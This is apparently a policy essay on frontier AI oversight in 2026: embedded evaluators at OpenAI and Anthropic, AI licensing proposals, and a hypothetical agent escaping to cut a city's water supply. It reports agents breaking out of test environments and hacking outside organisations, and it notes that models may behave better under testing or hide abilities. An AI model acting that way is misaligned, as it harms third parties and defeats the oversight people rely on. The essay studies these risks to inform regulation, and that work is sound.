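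Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder for a worried employee to reach the public through an assessor. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

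The other two assessors at OpenAI are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI.

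### Who pays the assessors?

METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges there that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what evaluators should see and report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

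Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest. An assessor that specialises in frontier models needs access to them, and only a few companies can give it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which Transluce could lose if OpenAI dislikes its first report. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Neither company has adopted anything like the lottery and central fund that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful.

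The assessors' right to describe restrictions partly makes up for this. If OpenAI refuses Transluce an important document, Transluce can publish the refusal, which may embarrass OpenAI into reconsidering. METR has already used a similar right at Anthropic. But the threat works only if outsiders care about the refusal, and no law in force requires either company to keep its assessors.

### The agents that left their test environments

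During the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. (Hugging Face has since held early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators.)

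By then, both companies had published safety frameworks and had recently let outsiders examine a closely related danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The breaches happened within months. They show that a company can publish its plans, invite reviewers in and still lose control of an agent. They don't prove that the frameworks and the study were useless, since there might have been more breaches without them.

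Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does embedded evaluation itself, but its argument about timing is sound. A report that a developer publishes with a new model comes too late to prevent harm the model does during training or testing.

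The breaches also led the European Commission to use its new enforcement powers against frontier developers for the first time. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

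On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

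Lawyers dispute whether the Commission has jurisdiction over the two incidents, because both happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest it could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If that argument fails, European officials could fine a company over a model it has put on the market but would have little power over a more dangerous one it is still testing.

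So far, disclosure has worked here much as it does in other industries. The companies reported what had happened, and a regulator that already had legal powers began asking questions. The Commission's requests for information show that the voluntary accounts did not satisfy it, but not yet that either company has changed its conduct because of the law.

### Has anything become safer?

Most of this evidence is about documents, and better documents need not mean safer models. A developer can publish a precise list of the promises it has weakened, or loosen the wording of its framework while its engineers improve the safeguards. Someone outside the company has to measure the safeguards more than once to tell how they have changed.

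Counting reported incidents would be a poor substitute, because the number of agents a company reports escaping from tests depends on how many tests it runs, how capable its agents are and how carefully it looks for breaches. A developer that improved its detection would probably report more incidents for a while, and could look worse than a competitor that had noticed none.

The best sign of a practical change so far is in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. METR reported gaps in that monitoring in October 2026, and OpenAI now monitors some training that it did not when METR began its work. OpenAI may have been planning this anyway. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another assessment, which could show whether OpenAI has closed the gaps if METR looks for them again.

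## Should the most capable AI models be licensed?

A developer can sell access to a frontier model that runs on its own computers, keep the model for its own staff, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. The six tests for destructive goods give different results for each of these three uses, and a licence that covered only sales would miss much of the danger.

### The six tests applied to AI

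The developer of a frontier model could not pay for the worst harm people fear the model could cause. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, more than any company is worth. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic of that size, its developer would go bankrupt after paying a small part of the damages. A start-up that had published the model's weights could pay even less.

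People disagree about how much more likely models make such a disaster. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues were sceptical in 2023. They discussed a widely reported MIT exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. They showed that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. They also recalled a 2010 panic over amateur biologists that came to nothing. But they were comparing Wikipedia with the chatbots of 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

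Most of the victims would be outsiders, such as people who catch a disease or lose electricity because of a hacker, and who may never have used the model. In the summer of 2026, escaped AI agents attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part in anyone's tests. When a company uses a model only internally, the model has no customers who could punish the company by going elsewhere. People disagree about who should answer for harm that users cause on purpose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) compares AI to the telephone network, since nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler made a call. The comparison is weaker if the model also plans the swindle, because a phone company only carries the call.

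Whether anyone can limit the harm from a model depends heavily on who holds its weights. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, though this won't help people already harmed. The same is true of a model used internally, unless somebody steals the weights or the model copies itself elsewhere. Nobody can recall published weights. Ball notes that people who have them can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor what they do.

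Small AI failures are common enough to study, but no model has yet caused a pandemic or anything comparable. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, contrast this with liver damage from drugs, which regulators know how to measure and have studied for decades. Experts cannot reliably estimate the probability of many AI harms, and may not have imagined some of them. Before 2008, regulators' stress tests of banks similarly left out a large enough fall in house prices. It is unclear whether small AI failures are much of a guide to large ones. Public release at least lets millions of users find faults, while outsiders see very little of how a company uses a model internally.

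Some users want to cause harm, so a warning that a model is good at breaking into computers would attract a thief even though it would put off a hospital. A developer that sells access can turn customers away and watch for suspicious requests, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. When a developer uses a model only internally, there are no buyers to warn, and the danger comes from employees who misuse the model and outsiders who steal it.

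Finally, some information about a model is dangerous to publish. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think developers can safely describe how they train a model to behave well, but that the details of a particular safeguard, such as a monitor that looks for forbidden requests, could help someone get around it. They would give the public a summary and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also see a risk specific to disclosing internal use. Rivals may speed up if they learn that a company has shifted much of its computing power to its own research.

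By these tests, the case for requiring permission is strongest for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can reverse the decision. Internal use also raises serious concerns, mainly because outsiders see little of it. AI laws regulate selling access most closely, although it is the easiest of the three to correct afterwards.

### Harm before any product goes on sale

A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that there is little risk of anybody seizing it for another purpose. AI developers, by contrast, use new models themselves before selling them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, after 24 hours of testing for dangerous behaviour. A model can therefore cause harm before any release report is due, as OpenAI's models did when they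 breached Hugging Face.

Much of this internal work is AI research. If a model has acquired the wrong goals, or an attacker has tampered with it, it could plant flaws in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers disclose how many of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how. They give equal priority to three other items:

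- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it would do about them;
- how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal use.

One proposal is for a company to report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its own models changes significantly. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but does not specify what information about that use the summaries must include.

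Outsiders would find these reports hard to check. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because written claims could later count against them. This seems optimistic, since Gujarat's pollution auditors also put false readings in writing. Inspection can reveal what a report leaves out. For example, David Rein, who works for METR, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

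In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report is evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but it doesn't measure the danger. "Many" could mean a small minority, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

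Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A law that required a licence only to sell a model would encourage companies to keep their models internal.

### Who wants licences?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early case for licensing. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for regulating frontier models specifically. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model after release, and models can spread quickly through theft, leaks and copying. A licensing authority can check a company's precautions before any rules are broken, whereas fines come afterwards.

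Licensing could apply to developing a model as well as to releasing it widely. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a new training run. The United States already controls some other research in this way. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even for test flights, and laboratories must register before they handle the most dangerous germs.

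Anderljung and colleagues did not want to license the models of 2023, because they thought licensing could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Their two conditions for licensing were evidence of possible large-scale harm and signs that other methods were inadequate. The evidence of danger is much stronger now that developers have reported agents escaping and attacking other organisations. It is harder to say that other methods are inadequate, because the European Union gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and Illinois's audits have not begun.

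Some American politicians already want to require licenses for advanced AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders support. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary could decide what counts as advanced, change the definition as the technology improved, and demand complete access to developers' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will back the bill.

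Other proposals would require no prior permission for a model but would let the government stop it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would grant this power, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

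### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Advocates of AI licensing often cite the FDA as an example. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA's system works because testing and the agency's veto strengthen each other. Companies test more thoroughly when the agency can reject their drugs, and the tests give the agency grounds for its decision. Companies also want to keep the agency's good opinion because they will need its approval for future drugs.

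Drug approval depends on knowing what the product is, and a drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. AI developers, by contrast, update their models frequently, and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update would have to be before the developer needed a new licence. The FDA has begun to address this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting makers get advance approval for a planned range of changes. But a device that detects tumours in scans has a single task, so officials can tell whether an update has made it worse.

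A general-purpose model has no single job to test. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot. Carpenter and Ezell add that behavioural tests can mislead, partly because training may teach a model to behave better in tests than in real use.

Drug trials are also hard to hide because they involve patients, doctors and hospitals, whereas a company can train and test a model without outsiders noticing. AI developers face nothing like the close supervision found in banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

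Approval might still work for the largest models. Training them takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and data centre owners may be able to tell when it is happening. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from registration and incident reports first, much as American drug law began with honest labels and reached full approval 56 years later. But they acknowledge that a severe enough disaster could leave a country with little chance to apply what it had learned.

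### Objections and replies

Guha and colleagues object that nobody has agreed on standards for general-purpose models. But a licensing authority could check for a few catastrophic abilities, such as helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus, without testing for every possible fault. If the results were unclear, it would withhold approval, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide while she asked for better evidence. The law would have to specify what evidence is enough, because a licensing requirement that no evidence could satisfy would amount to a ban that Congress had never voted for.

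Officials may lack the expertise that licensing requires. Ball notes that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress can leave them short of money even when both parties support their work. His example is the bureau that enforces limits on exports of AI chips. He concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire capable people. Fees from drug companies paid for the reviewers who made the FDA faster, and a few wealthy AI developers could easily afford similar fees. Even with that money, regulators might still rely on the companies' own experts, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

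Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the industry, as the cost of drug trials protects established drug companies. Ball worries that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and anyone else whose work AI threatens. They might ask, in the name of safety, for rules that protect their jobs. The best answer to both objections is a narrow law, which could apply only to companies that spend a great deal on AI and let officials refuse a licence only because of catastrophic risk. A spending threshold would still burden a company about to cross it, and might miss a small company with a dangerous model.

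In the United States, a licensing requirement might also violate the right to free speech. Courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled against licensing rules for exporting the source code of encryption software. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection as source code. But another appeals court held in 2001 that Congress may regulate what computer code does, even though code is a form of speech.

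How these principles apply to AI remains unsettled. Running a model for customers or staff looks more like operating a machine than publishing a book, so a licence to do that would probably be easier to defend than a licence to release weights. But under the six tests, the case for licensing is strongest for releasing weights. Quick decisions and prompt review by a judge would make a licensing scheme easier to defend, since the Supreme Court required both of film censors in 1965. Congress would also have to grant the licensing power clearly, because the Court has become reluctant to let agencies infer powers of great economic importance from vague laws.

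Foreign developers could ignore an American licence. Guha and colleagues point out that governments turned to controlling hardware because software exports were so hard to track. A country can still require a licence from anyone who sells access to a model there, as it does for imported medicines. Countries also don't always compete to have the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe's drug regulation was once laxer than America's and became stricter over time. But licensing the sale of access would not cover models that foreign companies use internally, or weights they publish for anyone to download.

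Guha and colleagues warn that restricting open weights could also leave regulators knowing less, because much of what researchers know about large models comes from studying open ones. A licence could exempt models without dangerous abilities, but it would keep the dangerous ones scarce only for a while. Ball expects any given ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in two years, which many organisations could afford. The delay would be worthwhile if governments and companies used it to repair vulnerable software and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

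### Private certifiers, or a licence for the company

Ball would prefer certification to a central regulator. A public commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

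His plan has an unusual defence against lenient certifiers. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Companies that shopped for generous credit ratings before 2008 did not face this risk.

The main weakness is that developers are rewarded for joining with protection from lawsuits, which matters least for disasters too large for them to pay for. Ball suggests that lawmakers could end the protection above a limit, such as $500 million in damage. He would also leave companies fully liable for harm from their own internal use, such as a model that escaped and defrauded people. But a certifier could only withdraw its certificate, and the developer could keep using the model.

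Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build AI models instead of regulating models one at a time. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug company, by contrast, usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. Rules for particular models also go out of date. Shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's computing threshold.

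Rules for the whole company can cover dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that knows little about biology and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. The company might also fail to guard a research secret that would let a hostile government build a powerful model.

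This is an argument against licensing each model, but not against all licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and their options range from simple disclosure to operating licences and constant inspections like those for nuclear plants. Licensing the company instead would cover internal use and avoid arguments over which update counts as a new model. However, a company with a good record could then release an unusually dangerous model without outside review.

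### One dangerous model under three designs

Three designs fall between disclosure alone and a licence for every frontier model. The government could require reports and keep the power to issue emergency orders. It could license verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Or it could require permission only for models that show a dangerous ability in a test.

Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research on day 0 and plans to release it on day 60. On day 20 its engineers discover that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Their managers believe the safeguards will hold and continue as planned. On day 45 an agent running the model escapes and shuts down a city's water supply. On day 47 the company works out what happened.

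The rules for the first two designs loosely follow the FRONTIER Act. The company must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and its next quarterly report on internal use is due on day 75. The verifier has staff inside the company, which the bill does not require.

| Design | Who outside the company learns of the danger, and when? | Who can stop the model? | Does the attack happen? |
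|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with emergency orders | The regulator, by day 50, from the incident report | The regulator, from day 50 | Yes |
| Licensed verifiers | The verifier, on day 22; the regulator, by day 35, if the verifier thinks disaster is imminent | The regulator, once it has the verifier's warning | Perhaps |
| Licence triggered by a measured ability | The licensing authority, on day 21, because the company must report the result | The law requires the company to stop on day 20; the authority decides whether it may resume | No, if the company obeys |

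Disclosure fails here because a worrying test result is not an incident. The regulator could act sooner only if an employee warned it.

The verifier learns of the result early but needs time to study it. Suppose it concludes on day 32 that the safeguards are inadequate. If it also thinks disaster is imminent, it must tell the regulator by day 35, which leaves the regulator ten days to issue an order. If it sees no immediate danger, it can only recommend changes, and the company has until day 46 to reply, by which time the water is already off. A verifier that visited only twice a year might have first learned about the model from news reports.

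The licence works best in this example, but only because the engineers ran the test on day 20. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger regulation, companies will have a reason not to look for them. A company that delayed the test until day 55 could lawfully use the model until then, and the attack would happen before the test. The law could prevent this by requiring an outsider to run the test before anyone uses the model for ordinary work. A licensed verifier could run it, so the second and third designs would work better together. None of the three would help if the model hid its ability during every test.

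The comparison changes if the test overstated the model's ability and the model was never dangerous. Disclosure would place almost no burden on the company, and a verifier would take up some of its staff's time. Under the licence, the model would go unused until officials decided, even if hospitals could have used it to find weaknesses in their own networks. A deadline would limit the delay, but Congress would have to decide whether the company could go ahead if officials missed it, as drug makers could under the drug law of 1938.

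Now suppose that the agent never escapes and the company publishes the model's weights on day 60. Under disclosure, the regulator might first learn about the break-in ability from the quarterly report on day 75. It could order the company to withdraw the model that afternoon, but thousands of people might already have copies.
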